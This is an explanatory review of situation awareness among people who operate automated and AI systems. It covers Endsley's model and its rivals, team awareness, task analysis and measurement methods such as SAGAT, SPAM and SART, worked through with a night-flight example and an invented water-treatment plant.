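# Situation awareness of people who work with automated and AI systems, and how it affects their decisions

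## What situation awareness is and how it enters a decision

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is around them, what it means, and what will happen next. Military aviators were interested in it as early as the First World War, and academic researchers began studying it in the late 1980s, first in pilots and air traffic controllers. It is now a standard subject in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and researchers have also applied it to medicine, power distribution, driving and the emergency services. Much of its practical importance comes from automation, because a machine that takes over part of a job also changes what the person working with it sees and expects, and that person may still have to make the important decision.

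A pilot is flying a small aircraft alone at night while the autopilot holds height and heading. She has 360 nautical miles to go at 120 knots and fuel for four hours, so she should arrive in three hours with an hour of fuel left. Then a headwind builds to 40 knots. The autopilot still works correctly, the airspeed indicator still reads 120 knots, and the fuel gauge falls at the rate she planned for, but the aircraft now makes only 80 knots over the ground. At that speed the trip will take four and a half hours, and she will run out of fuel 40 nautical miles short of the runway.

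The pilot is the operator here, the person who runs, monitors or supervises a system and must decide or step in when needed. Her awareness has three levels. At level 1 she perceives the relevant elements, including the ground speed. At level 2 she understands that, at this speed and with the fuel left, she has no margin. At level 3 she projects that she will come down 40 miles short. She moves from one level to the next using her mental model, which is her lasting knowledge of how wind, airspeed and fuel are related, not her knowledge of their state tonight. She may never look at the ground speed, because the autopilot has given no trouble on a hundred earlier flights. Researchers call this complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because the operator expects it to work. Because she is not flying by hand, she may also be out of the loop, meaning that she no longer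 takes part in controlling the process and is therefore slower or worse at taking over.

### Endsley's model

Most researchers start from the definition that Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, published in 1988. By her definition, a person with situation awareness perceives the elements of the surroundings "within a volume of time and space", comprehends what they mean and projects their state in the near future. Endsley built a full model around this definition in 1995, and Endsley and Jones (1997) restated the model for the US Air Force in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*.

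The relevant elements depend on the operator's goals, which shift. A fighter pilot dodging a missile attends to the missile, but if he stops monitoring the ground, he may fly into it. Avoiding the ground is still one of his goals, even while he is not working on it. Endsley and Jones conclude that operators need information for the goals they are pursuing and also for those they have set aside, because without the latter they cannot tell when to switch.

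Attention limits situation awareness because a person who gives more of it to one element has less for the others. Endsley reviewed US accident reports on commercial airliners and traced 31% of the accidents involving pilot error to poor awareness caused by attention problems in acquiring data. Working memory, the small store in which people briefly hold and combine information, also limits awareness. People new to a job must use it for all their integrating of information and predicting of what will happen next, and it fills up quickly.

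With experience, people can work around both limits. An expert's mental model directs attention to the features that matter and includes prototype situations that the expert can recognise. A trained pilot who sees several hostile jets in a certain spacing (level 1) recognises a known formation (level 2) and can tell how it is likely to attack (level 3), with little conscious effort. The model also supplies default values where data are missing. Endsley and Jones use this to explain why most American pilots lost in the air war over Vietnam were lost in their first ten missions, before they had built such models. Their explanation is plausible, though the weakest pilots would tend to be lost early in any case.

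People process information faster when it fits their expectations, but they make more errors when it does not. Well-practised routines take little attention, but they also make people less responsive to anything new. Endsley and Jones therefore describe good awareness as alternating between looking for facts relevant to current goals and changing goals in response to striking facts. Operators need to do both because they miss warnings if they only pursue goals and become overwhelmed if they only react to events.

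In this model, situation awareness is a state of knowledge, distinct from the process of acquiring it, and it exists only in a person's mind. Sensors detect part of the environment, the display shows part of what the sensors detect, and the operator takes in part of what the display shows. A system may therefore contain the ground speed without the pilot being aware of it.

### Awareness, decision and performance

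Endsley's model separates situation awareness from the decision that follows and the performance that results. Awareness and decision are still closely linked, because experienced people seldom compare options. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders mostly classified the situation, which led them to a response they already knew. Endsley and Jones cite a similar analysis of 183 decisions by tactical commanders, 95% of which followed this pattern. If that is right, experts have mostly decided what to do once they have classified the situation. Long-range planning is an exception, because people have time to weigh alternatives.

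How people form their picture of a situation also affects their decisions. In a study of Patriot air defence officers that Endsley and Jones report, the order in which officers received the same information changed their engagement decisions by as much as a factor of five.

Still, awareness, decision and outcome can differ in quality. Suppose the pilot has noticed the headwind and knows that she will run out of fuel 40 miles short. If she presses on anyway because she has promised to be home and hopes that the wind will drop, she has made a bad decision despite excellent awareness. If she correctly decides to divert, but fog has closed the only airfield in range, her awareness and decision are both good and the outcome is poor. Now suppose she has noticed nothing, but lands halfway because she is tired. The outcome is fine, but her awareness had no part in it.

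In a 1990 study of air combat, Endsley found that awareness was related to performance only among pilots who had the technical and operational ability to use what they knew. Pilots with poor awareness did not necessarily perform poorly if they realised they had lost track of the situation and flew more cautiously. Endsley and Jones conclude that good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. The size of the effect varies from study to study.

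That finding about pilots who knew they had lost track introduces confidence as a factor separate from the picture itself. A person with a good picture of the situation and high confidence in it will probably act well. With low confidence, the same person hesitates or keeps gathering information and accomplishes little. Someone who knows their picture is poor will hold back, which may avert the worst. The dangerous case is a poor picture held with high confidence, because that person acts boldly and tends to pull others along. An operator therefore needs a sense of how far to trust the picture as well as the picture itself.

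Automation further weakens the link between awareness and performance. Adams, Tenney and Pew, psychologists who wrote on pilots' awareness in 1995, pointed out that a pilot can perform well in automated flight with minimal awareness. Without the headwind, the pilot in the example could have monitored nothing for three hours and still arrived on time. A good record from a period when the automation worked well is therefore weak evidence that its operators knew what was going on.

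### What complexity does to each level

A situation is complex here when it contains many interacting elements, when it keeps changing whether or not the operator does anything, and when some of the information about it is missing, late or wrong. The machine adds its own complexity. Endsley and Jones hold that the more complex a system is to operate, the more mental work a given level of awareness requires.

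At level 1, the problem is too much information. The command centre in the 1991 Gulf War had the equipment to handle over 700,000 telephone calls and 152,000 messages a day, far more than anyone could sort through. Under light or moderate workload, a person's awareness may be good or bad regardless of effort. Under very heavy workload it declines, because the person can attend to only some of the information. Stress makes this worse by narrowing attention to whatever seems central.

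Level 2 awareness is harder to reach because the elements interact. Each instrument in the pilot's cockpit, including airspeed and fuel flow, gives a normal reading, and the problem appears only when the pilot combines ground speed, distance and fuel. When information conflicts, people must also decide which source to believe, and they are slow to give up a picture of the situation once they have formed it. In 1944 the German command had information pointing to a landing in Normandy, but it continued to believe the invasion would come at Calais, partly because the Allies had invented an army corps, with its own radio traffic, to support that belief.

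Projection, at level 3, is among the most taxing parts of situation awareness because it requires knowing how the elements will affect one another, and small uncertainties can reverse the answer. If the headwind drops to 20 knots for the whole trip, the pilot lands with 24 minutes of fuel left, but at 30 knots the tanks empty as she reaches the runway. A ten-knot error in the forecast, in either direction, changes whether she should divert. A well-developed mental model offsets a good deal of this difficulty, but it takes long training to build, so Endsley and Jones advise designers to avoid very complex systems and displays where they can.

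### The perceptual cycle

Endsley's model of situation awareness is by far the most cited. Salmon (2008), in *Distributed Situation Awareness*, a doctoral thesis that compares the main models, credits it with being intuitive, letting researchers measure each level, and helping designers work out what information people need. But Salmon objects that the model runs in one direction, from perceiving to understanding to projecting, and that it treats the person as a passive receiver. Drivers sometimes arrive with no memory of the road, which counts as poor awareness by Endsley's standard. Yet they drove competently, presumably because they could anticipate most of the road without inspecting it.

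The main alternative among theories of individual situation awareness comes from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who in 1976 described perception as a cycle. A person's expectations, which Neisser called schemata, direct where the person looks. The person takes in some of the available information, which changes those expectations and so directs the next look. Smith and Hancock applied this idea to situation awareness in 1995. They located awareness in the interaction between person and world, as both the process and its product. Air traffic controllers speak of "losing the picture", and Smith and Hancock hold that awareness both builds that picture and lets the controller recognize when it is no longer adequate.

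This explains the night flight rather well. The pilot expects an uneventful trip, so she checks the fuel gauge and the airspeed. Both readings confirm her expectation, so she keeps checking the same two instruments. Calling this a level 1 failure is accurate but doesn't explain why she never looked at the ground speed.

The cycle differs less from Endsley's model than the polemics suggest. In Endsley and Jones's account, too, goals and expectations steer attention, and events correct goals. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, most of whom are on the other side of the debate from Endsley, acknowledge in their 2017 review *State-of-Science* that mainstream models allow for misleading expectations and that critics' charge of linearity is itself contentious. The cycle is more realistic but harder to use. Salmon, who prefers it as a description, concedes that researchers find it hard to measure awareness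 in its terms and have applied it far less.

### Awareness spread over people and tools

A more radical alternative is that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and devices, as Stanton, Stewart and colleagues propose in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006). They define it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". In their example of a fire crew, nobody has the complete picture. A handheld gas analyser senses a toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. A firefighter reads the meter, concludes that he is at risk and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees him pause in the doorway and, without a word being spoken, infers that the gas endangers the whole crew and switches to a defensive response.

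From this they propose that human and non-human agents each hold some of the awareness and see the scene differently, and that whether two agents' awareness overlaps depends on their goals. They also propose that agents may communicate through behaviour and custom as well as speech, which can confuse newcomers, and that one agent can make up for another's lapse, as when a colleague warns a firefighter who has not looked at his meter. Stanton, Salmon and Walker later add in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* that agents maintain the system's awareness through exchanges, or transactions, in which each uses the information it receives for its own purposes.

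An obvious objection is that a gas analyser is not aware of anything. Endsley and Jones hold that awareness exists only in human cognition. The 2006 paper uses the word in a weaker sense, for devices that hold information relevant to the context, and even allows the interpretation that the analyser perceives, the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects. On that interpretation, much of the disagreement is about what "awareness" means, but the two sides also disagree about what to study. An analyst who follows Endsley asks whether the person who must decide knows enough, while one who follows Stanton and Salmon asks how information travels between people and tools, and where it gets stuck.

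Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows why both questions are useful. Ice blocked the three tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the 2017 review by Stanton and colleagues, the crew did not understand why it had disconnected, what control inputs would stabilise the aircraft, or that they had stalled and were descending fast. A study of the pilots alone would miss how losing the airspeed measurement left them unable to explain what was happening. But a system-level account cannot replace the individual one, because all the necessary information may be present in a system while the person at the controls lacks a crucial part of it.

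Stanton, Salmon and Walker themselves conclude that no single theory is best. They consider models of the individual suited to stable tasks with a known right way to do them, such as a pre-flight checklist, and system models suited to work that changes and is not confined to one person. Teichmann, Kaugerand and colleagues (2025), in *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research*, still report no agreement on whether awareness is something an individual has or something that emerges from a system. Another criticism, that investigators infer a loss of awareness from an accident and then use that loss to explain the accident, applies to all of these theories.

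### Team awareness and shared awareness

Endsley defines team awareness as the degree to which every member of a team has the awareness that their own responsibilities require, and shared awareness as the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things more than one of them needs to know.

If the night flight had a co-pilot who spotted the headwind and assumed the captain had too, when the captain had not, team awareness would be deficient because the captain also needs to know about it. Endsley and Jones stress that one member's perfect knowledge does not make up for another's ignorance when both need the information. Shared awareness fails differently when both members have a picture of the situation but the pictures conflict. If the pilot and the weapons officer of a strike aircraft have different ideas of where the target is, the officer may release the weapon at the wrong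 moment.

Endsley and Jones limit shared awareness to the information that team members' roles have in common. Stanton and Salmon doubt that two people understand even that information identically. When a controller sends an instruction to a cockpit, the pilot who is flying and the pilot who is monitoring each relate it to a different job, so their awareness is at best compatible. Both positions give designers much the same reason not to send all the information to everyone, but they differ on whether to test two operators for the same answer or for answers that fit together.

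Researchers use these terms differently, which matters when comparing results. Eduardo Salas, a psychologist who studies teams, and colleagues defined team awareness in 1995 as "the shared understanding of a situation among team members at one point in time". That is close to what Endsley calls shared awareness. A team could score well on it even if one specialist didn't know something that only that specialist needed to know.

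### Awareness when one of the team is an AI system

Researchers distinguish three kinds of awareness in operators who work with AI systems. Task awareness concerns the work and its surroundings. Agent awareness concerns what the AI system is doing, how reliable it is in these conditions and what it will do next. Teamwork awareness concerns the joint effort, above all who is responsible for what at this moment. For example, a programmer might supervise an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools and pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. While the agent moves customer records to a new database, the programmer may know how many records have moved (task) and that the agent is about to delete the old copies (agent), but not realise that checking the backup was the programmer's own job (teamwork).

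The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on military teams, uses slightly different categories. It puts the division of labour under the task environment, along with goals, plans and the modes of the machines, and treats awareness of the teammate and awareness of oneself as separate items. For a person, self-awareness includes knowing that fatigue or overload is reducing their ability to do the job. For an AI system, it means only being able to track its own performance and limits so that it can alert a person in time. The committee adds that this does not imply any form of consciousness.

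The committee also explains why such knowledge has become harder to keep. An operator can learn the division of labour once, as part of a mental model, if the machine always does the same part of the work. When tasks pass back and forth between person and AI system, the division changes from minute to minute, and the operator has to keep track of it as they would an aircraft's position. People and AI systems also take in different data and interpret them differently, so their understanding of the situation can diverge even when neither has made an obvious mistake. In 2022 the committee still listed methods for improving people's awareness of AI systems as a research gap.

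### The four stages a machine can take over

A machine can erode, support or bypass a person's awareness, depending on which part of the work it does. Human-factors researchers commonly divide that work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. Gathering information mostly affects level 1 awareness, and analysing it mostly affects levels 2 and 3. Selecting an action is the decision itself, and carrying it out is the part of performance that others can see.

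The treatment of type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes too little insulin to control its blood sugar, illustrates each stage. A sensor under the skin gathers information by measuring glucose every few minutes. Software analyzes the readings for a trend and warns that glucose will be too low in half an hour. A dose calculator selects an action by proposing two units of insulin, and a pump carries it out by delivering them. A designer can automate any one of these stages and leave the rest to the wearer, or connect all four so that the pump adjusts the dose by itself. The degree of automation, as researchers call it, is higher when later stages are automated and, within a stage, when the machine has more authority. For example, a calculator that proposes a dose has less authority than one whose dose goes ahead unless the wearer objects.

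When all four stages are connected, the wearer may go for days without thinking about glucose. But if the wearer decides to go for a run, which lowers glucose, the sensor detects the drop only after it has begun. Until then, only the wearer has the information to foresee it.

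## Working out what operators need to know and measuring whether they know it

What people need to know at work depends on what they are trying to achieve, and a machine's screens can be a poor guide to it. Someone wearing an insulin pump, for example, has to allow for a run planned for that afternoon, but the pump shows nothing about it. The usual way to find out what a job demands is goal-directed task analysis, in which an analyst interviews experienced people about their goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision needs at all three levels of awareness. The answers then form the basis for questions that test whether operators have that information while they work.

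The example from here on is an invented drinking-water plant. The plant takes water from a river, cleans it, adds chlorine to kill germs, and pumps it to a storage tank above a town. An AI system reads the sensors and recommends pump speeds and chemical doses. One operator on each shift accepts or changes these recommendations and is responsible for the water.

### From goals to information

*Protocols for CTA*, a handbook of methods for studying the thinking that a job requires, divides the analysis into eight steps. The analyst reads about the work, interviews experts, drafts a hierarchy of goals, and adds the decisions and information that each goal requires. The analyst then shows the draft to the experts, revises it, repeats both steps until the hierarchy is complete, and sends the result to a larger group for checking. This often takes three to ten interview sessions, which should last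 two hours at most. The handbook recommends interviewing experts one at a time, since a talkative expert can keep another from speaking, and sending two interviewers, so that one can ask questions while the other reviews the notes.

At the water plant, the overall goal is to supply the town with enough safe water. Below it the analyst might write three main goals: keep the water safe to drink, keep enough of it in the tank, and keep the pumps and chemical supplies in working order. One subgoal of keeping the water safe is to keep enough chlorine in the water that leaves the plant. "Accept or change the recommended dose" does not belong on the chart because it is a task, and tasks change with the technology. Operators had to keep enough chlorine in the water before the plant bought its AI system, and they will still have to if the plant switches it off.

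Each subgoal requires decisions, which the analyst writes as questions. "How much chlorine will the water need over the next few hours?" is a decision in the handbook's sense because the operator must combine several facts and look ahead to answer it. "Is there enough chlorine?" does not qualify because the answer is yes or no. "What is the chlorine reading?" asks for a single fact, which belongs further down, with the information.

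Suppose the operator has to answer it on a wet afternoon. At level 1 she needs to know that the plant is adding 2.0 milligrams of chlorine to each litre, that 0.8 milligrams are left at the outlet, and that it is raining upstream. At level 2 she needs to understand that the water is using up 1.2 milligrams, compared with 0.9 an hour ago, because the rain is washing soil and leaves into the river, and that the outlet reading is only 0.3 above the plant's minimum of 0.5. At level 3 she projects that the reading, which fell by 0.3 in the past hour, will reach the minimum in another hour. Since a new dose takes 40 minutes to show at the outlet, she has 20 minutes to raise the dose.

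Experts rarely lay out their knowledge like this. They tend to name data ("I watch the outlet reading"), and the analyst has to ask what they use it for to learn about the margin and the trend. Others start with a judgement, such as "I need to know what the river is doing", and the analyst has to ask which facts about the river go into it. The chart should also include information that operators would want but cannot get, because a chart limited to what the sensors measure would not show what is missing from the plant's current screens. For example, organic matter in the river belongs on the chart even if the plant has no sensor for it.

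The handbook also tells analysts to list information without reference to technology, which is awkward when an AI system shares the work. An analyst who followed that advice would leave out one of the afternoon's most important facts, that the recommended dose rests on a river reading that stopped updating two hours ago, before the rain. One remedy is to finish the chart without the AI system, then go through it again and ask, for every decision the system contributes to, what the operator must know about its data and its limits. Interviews help less with this second pass, because nobody is yet an expert in working with a system that the plant has just installed.

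Watching people work fills part of that gap. The National Academies committee describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only in the clinics. Analysts can also use observation to check the chart. For example, if an operator phones the next plant upstream to ask when the muddy water went past, and nothing on the chart explains the call, the chart lacks "expected arrival of muddy water". An item that other experts rely on stays on the chart even if one expert never uses it, because that person may not have met the situation that calls for it.

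Two careful analysts can still produce different charts. The handbook acknowledges that the analysis involves a fair degree of subjectivity from both the analyst and the experts. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, write that the published instructions for turning such a chart into good test questions remain largely conceptual.

### Freezing a simulation to ask

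The best-known way to use the chart is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The experimenter runs a simulation of the job, freezes it at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks every screen and asks the operator about the situation. Most of the correct answers come from the simulator's records. An expert with access to all the data answers the questions about understanding and projection that the computer cannot settle.

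For the water plant, four of the questions might look like this, at a freeze during the wet afternoon.

| What the question tests | Question | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | How much chlorine is in the water leaving the plant? | 0.7 to 0.9 milligrams per litre |
| Level 2 | Is the water using up more chlorine than an hour ago, less, or the same? | More |
| Level 3 | If nobody changes the dose, when will the chlorine reach the minimum? | In 40 to 60 minutes |
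| Awareness of the AI system | How old is the river reading behind the recommended dose? | More than an hour |

Moens and colleagues collected the published advice on when to freeze a scenario and question the operator. The experimenter should wait at least three minutes before the first freeze so that the operator can build up an understanding of the situation, and then freeze at random moments three to six minutes apart, at least two or three times per scenario. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions. Twelve questions in two minutes leave ten seconds for each, so most have to be multiple choice. Operators also need three to five practice freezes beforehand, or their first scores will partly reflect confusion about the procedure.

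The questions at each freeze should be drawn at random from the whole pool, because people shift their attention to whatever they expect to be asked about (Endsley, in Garland and Endsley's conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, 1995). If every freeze at the water plant asked about chlorine, the operators would watch the chlorine, and their scores would rise while their awareness of the tank fell. Operators should guess when they are unsure, because experienced people also fill gaps with likely values in real work. Blank answers count as wrong.

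These timings come largely from aviation, and a water plant changes more slowly. The closest published model is a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms, which Collier and Follesø describe in Garland and Endsley's volume. It covers 35 measurements, such as the level in a pressure vessel, with three questions about each: how it has developed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will develop over the next few minutes. A computer picks 12 of the resulting 105 questions at each freeze. Participants answer with a trend ("increase", "same" or "decrease") rather than an exact value. The scenarios ran for around two hours, and in one of them the experimenters froze the simulator 13 times. Licensed operators scored better than unlicensed laboratory staff, as one would hope, but the early studies were small, two of them with only two participants.

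Endsley suggests counting an answer as correct if it falls within a tolerance band, for instance within 10 miles per hour of the true ground speed. The band should depend on what an error would lead the operator to do. On the wet afternoon, the true answer to the level 3 question is 60 minutes. An operator who answers 90 thinks she has 50 minutes in which to raise the dose, when she has 20. An operator who answers 45 will only act sooner than she has to. The band in the table therefore extends below the true value but not above it. Richard Mogford, who studied air traffic controllers, proposed instead setting the limits by measuring how accurately skilled operators remember each item and accepting that level of accuracy.

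Test questions should not all count equally, either. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a page of advice for aviation specialists, cites an experiment in which controllers recalled twice as much about "hot" aircraft, which they had to control a great deal, as about "cold" ones. Remembering a lot about cold aircraft may even indicate poorer awareness. A water operator who knew the stock of every chemical but not the chlorine trend would do well on a test that weighted all questions equally.

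For the same reason, experimenters should not combine scores from different levels. Suppose operators without the AI system answer 70% of level 1 questions and 70% of level 3 questions correctly, while operators with it answer 90% and 50% correctly. Both groups average 70%, which hides that people who use the system are better at noticing the readings but worse at predicting what will happen next.

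These tests need more data than newcomers expect. Endsley reports that 30 to 60 answers to each question, for each version of the system, have been adequate when the same people use all versions. If the water plant has 24 questions and asks 12 at each freeze, each question comes up at every second freeze on average, so 30 answers require 60 freezes. At three freezes per run, that is 20 runs, or two for each of ten operators. Comparing the plant with and without the AI system doubles this to four runs per operator. Endsley also advises leaving half the runs without freezes if the experiment also measures performance, which brings the total to eight runs per operator.

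### Scoring true-or-false statements

An experimenter can also show the operator statements and ask whether each is true. This is quick, but people can score well by agreeing with everything. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure how well a person tells true statements from false ones and, separately, how inclined they are to answer "true".

Suppose a freeze at the water plant presents ten true statements ("chlorine at the outlet has fallen over the past hour") and ten false ones ("the tank is filling"). Calling a true statement true is a hit, and calling a false one true is a false alarm. One operator scores 8 hits and 3 false alarms, and another scores 9 hits and 6 false alarms. The second operator recognised more of the true statements but also accepted more than half of the false ones.

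The measure of ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which equals z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate). The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so a proportion of 0.5 becomes 0 and larger proportions become positive.

- For 8 hits and 3 false alarms, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.3) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.37.
- For 9 hits and 6 false alarms, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.6) is 0.25, so d′ is about 1.03.

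A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell true statements from false ones. The tendency to say "true" is measured separately, as minus half the sum of the two z values. It is −0.16 for the first operator and −0.77 for the second, and a more negative number means a stronger tendency. This tendency matters when an AI system supplies much of what operators hear about a plant, because someone who accepts any plausible statement may also accept a plausible but wrong recommendation.

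Ten statements of each kind are too few for a precise score. If the first operator had recognised just one more true statement, d′ would have been 1.81. Ten out of ten gives an infinite z, so analysts usually replace it with something like 9.5 out of ten. Collier and Follesø used a related measure, A′, which doesn't assume a bell curve and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. The two water operators rank in the same order on A′, at 0.83 and 0.77.

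McGuinness, in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, a method for military command exercises, adds a confidence rating to each true-or-false answer. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, also use signal detection theory to model and measure awareness. Confidence ratings let the experimenter check how well people judge the accuracy of their own picture of the situation. The second water operator was right about 13 of 20 statements, or 65%. If she was 90% confident on average, she had a poor picture of the situation and was dangerously sure of it.

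### Does freezing spoil the measurement?

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots and cockpit automation, objected in 1995 that stopping a simulation to ask pilots about particular aspects of it probably disturbs the awareness the investigator wants to observe. A question can remind people of something they had stopped thinking about, or lead them to watch particular things when the simulation resumes. A related objection is that blanking the screen during the questions tests memory rather than awareness, since in real work the operator could look at the display.

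In an experiment reported in Garland and Endsley's volume, Endsley tested whether stopping a simulation to ask questions disturbs pilots' performance. Six former fighter pilots each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. Before a third of the missions, Endsley told them that only their performance would be measured. Before the rest, she told them that the simulation might stop for questions, and in half of those it stopped once, for two minutes. The pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. They lost their own aircraft slightly more often when they expected a stop that never came, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

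That result is evidence against large effects, but weaker evidence against small ones, because there were only six pilots and the analysis treated their 90 missions as independent. Later studies support the same conclusion. Moens and colleagues report that 11 studies checked whether SAGAT harmed performance or workload, and none found that it did.

These replies do not fully answer Sarter and Woods, who were worried about awareness, because they rely on measures of performance. People can perform well with poor awareness and badly with good awareness, so unchanged performance does not show that the questions left awareness unchanged. Moens and colleagues treat the effect on awareness as unresolved, and some participants do find the freezes disruptive. Drawing the questions at random reduces the problem because operators cannot tell which item matters. An experimenter can also compare answers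 at the first freeze with those at later ones. A jump in scores after the first freeze would suggest that people are learning from the questions where to look.

The evidence on memory supports SAGAT. Endsley's meta-analysis found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, and in the earlier experiments people could report on the situation for five or six minutes into a freeze without their memory of it fading. Experts remember a situation in an organised form that lasts longer than a few seconds. But the memory objection is partly valid in slow work. A water operator who can't remember the outlet reading but would check it before every decision is at little disadvantage, so there is good reason to ask her about trends and consequences more often than about numbers.

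Freezing also shows what the operator knows but not why she gets something wrong. If she wrongly answers that chlorine use is steady, she may never have opened the trend screen, or she may have misread it. A record of the screens she opened can help tell which.

### Measures that let the work continue

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, she accepts it when she has time, and the experimenter records how long she takes to answer correctly. Operators can therefore score well by knowing where to look, even if they don't remember the answer. This is reasonable in a plant where finding a fact in five seconds is nearly as good as remembering it, but it would suit a fighter pilot under attack less well, because the pilot may not have time to look.

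SPAM lets operators choose when to answer, so they put off questions until a quiet moment. The method therefore samples the busiest minutes least, and answer times tend to vary with workload. Operators can also look up answers on their screens. If the experimenter asks whether the water is using more chlorine than an hour ago, the operator can check and answer correctly within seconds, though she might never have thought to check on her own. SPAM then measures how fast she can find the fact when prompted, but with a machine that runs smoothly for months, the risk is that nothing prompts her to look. SPAM can also disrupt the work even though it doesn't pause it, since 6 of 15 studies found that it harmed performance or raised workload.

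Observer ratings come from an expert who watches and scores behaviour. They are common in medicine, where trained raters judge surgeons and anaesthetists on non-technical skills, including awareness. An observer at the water plant could note that the operator checked the outlet trend after the rain began and warned the day shift. This helps with training because it shows what to practise, but the observer cannot see how she interpreted the trend. Raters also tend to agree less about awareness than about skills such as communication. Observers' scores rose with SAGAT scores in one infantry study, but the study had only 14 participants.

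Eye trackers continuously record where a person looks and for how long. They capture level 1 at best, since a person can look at a reading without taking it in or understanding it. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or one of its variants, four found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure, and testing several measures gives an experimenter more chances of finding one. How often and how long people look at things corresponds better with awareness than blinking or pupil size, on which two reviews disagree. Lighting, age, glasses, workload and emotion all affect the readings. Heart rate has the same problem, because effort and stress also raise it. One review found three studies that compared recordings of brain activity with question-based scores, and the two agreed in all three, but that is too few studies to rely on.

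A plant manager can't skip these steps and judge what the operators know by whether the water stayed safe, for the same reason that the outcome wasn't a reliable guide on the autopilot flight.

### Why people misjudge their own awareness

The easiest way to measure situation awareness is to ask people afterwards how aware they were. The most popular questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which has scales for how well people understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. Researchers usually calculate the score by adding the ratings for understanding and available attention, then subtracting the rating for demand.

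Suppose the water operator rates her understanding, demand and supply from 1 to 7. On a quiet night she rates understanding 5, demand 1 and supply 6, which gives a SART score of 5 − (1 − 6) = 10. On the wet afternoon only her demand rating changes, to 6, and her score halves to 5, although she reports understanding both situations equally well. This is why critics say SART largely measures workload, and Moens and colleagues confirm that SART scores correlate with a standard workload scale.

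SART and similar questionnaires have a more basic problem, which is that people cannot report what they have not noticed. On the quiet night, the operator may feel fully aware because the recommended settings look normal and nothing has gone wrong, even though the river sensor has been dead for two hours. Her rating reflects her confidence, which also depends on other things, such as how the shift turned out. People who succeeded tend to rate their awareness higher than people who failed, whatever they knew at the time. Errors in memory also affect ratings made after a long shift.

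In most of the studies in Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, SART self-ratings did not correlate significantly with SAGAT or SPAM scores, and the rest found only moderate correlations. One study that used QUASA found that people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but less accurate. SART is still useful as a measure of confidence, and an experimenter who collects it alongside SAGAT can see who is overconfident. But it is a poor way to find out whether a new AI system has left operators less aware, because a system that takes over work lowers the demand on attention, which raises SART scores.

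### How far to trust the comparison

Moens and colleagues searched for every systematic review of awareness measurement and found 14, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 tools. For most tools, they found little evidence of any kind that the tool measures what it is meant to measure. SAGAT had by far the most evidence, and they call it the current gold standard.

Much of the evidence comes from Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. It mainly compares methods by sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had reason to expect, such as between novices and experts or between two displays. Endsley reports a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT, 73% for real-time probes and 64% for SPAM.

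The 94% figure comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, a large enough sample and separate scores for each question or level. Across all 152 SAGAT studies the figure was 85.5%, which implies roughly 80% for the 88 that did not follow the full procedure, for example by asking questions only at the end of a run. Someone who plans a quick version of SAGAT should therefore expect results closer to 80%. SAGAT's lead over SPAM is also smaller, though still sizeable, across all the studies of each method.

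The whole comparison should be treated with caution. Endsley invented SAGAT and wrote the reviews that support its validity, though they summarise more than 200 studies by many different teams. Bakdash and colleagues criticised this meta-analysis, which first appeared online in 2019, for filtering results by statistical significance, a practice that can exaggerate how well a measure predicts performance. Studies that detect nothing are also less likely to be published, which would inflate the apparent sensitivity of every method. There is little evidence about reliability. In one study of nursing students, a statistic of how strongly answers to different questions correlate ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. The low values are less worrying than they look, because answers about chlorine, pumps and the tank do not have to correlate as answers on a personality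 test do.

How well a measure fits a theory affects how good it appears. SAGAT tests whether people know the facts, their meaning and their future, which are the three parts of Endsley's definition, and researchers often check other tools against SAGAT. A tool for something else, such as how information moves through a control room, would do badly by that standard but might still be what an analyst needs. In the water plant, questioning the operator would show that she did not know the river sensor had stopped, but not that a maintenance log had recorded it an hour earlier and nobody had passed it on. Moens and colleagues found few tools for measuring the awareness of a whole system, and most of the work they found models that awareness instead of measuring it.

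### When nobody can stop the plant

Most of these methods need a simulator, because freezing a live plant would be dangerous or impossible. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) address the same problem for military systems, whose final tests must resemble combat, in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. They recommend adding short, separate simulator sessions, or a small exercise with planned pauses in which the testers control events and so know the right answers. They caution against relying on questionnaires when awareness is a critical part of the system under test.

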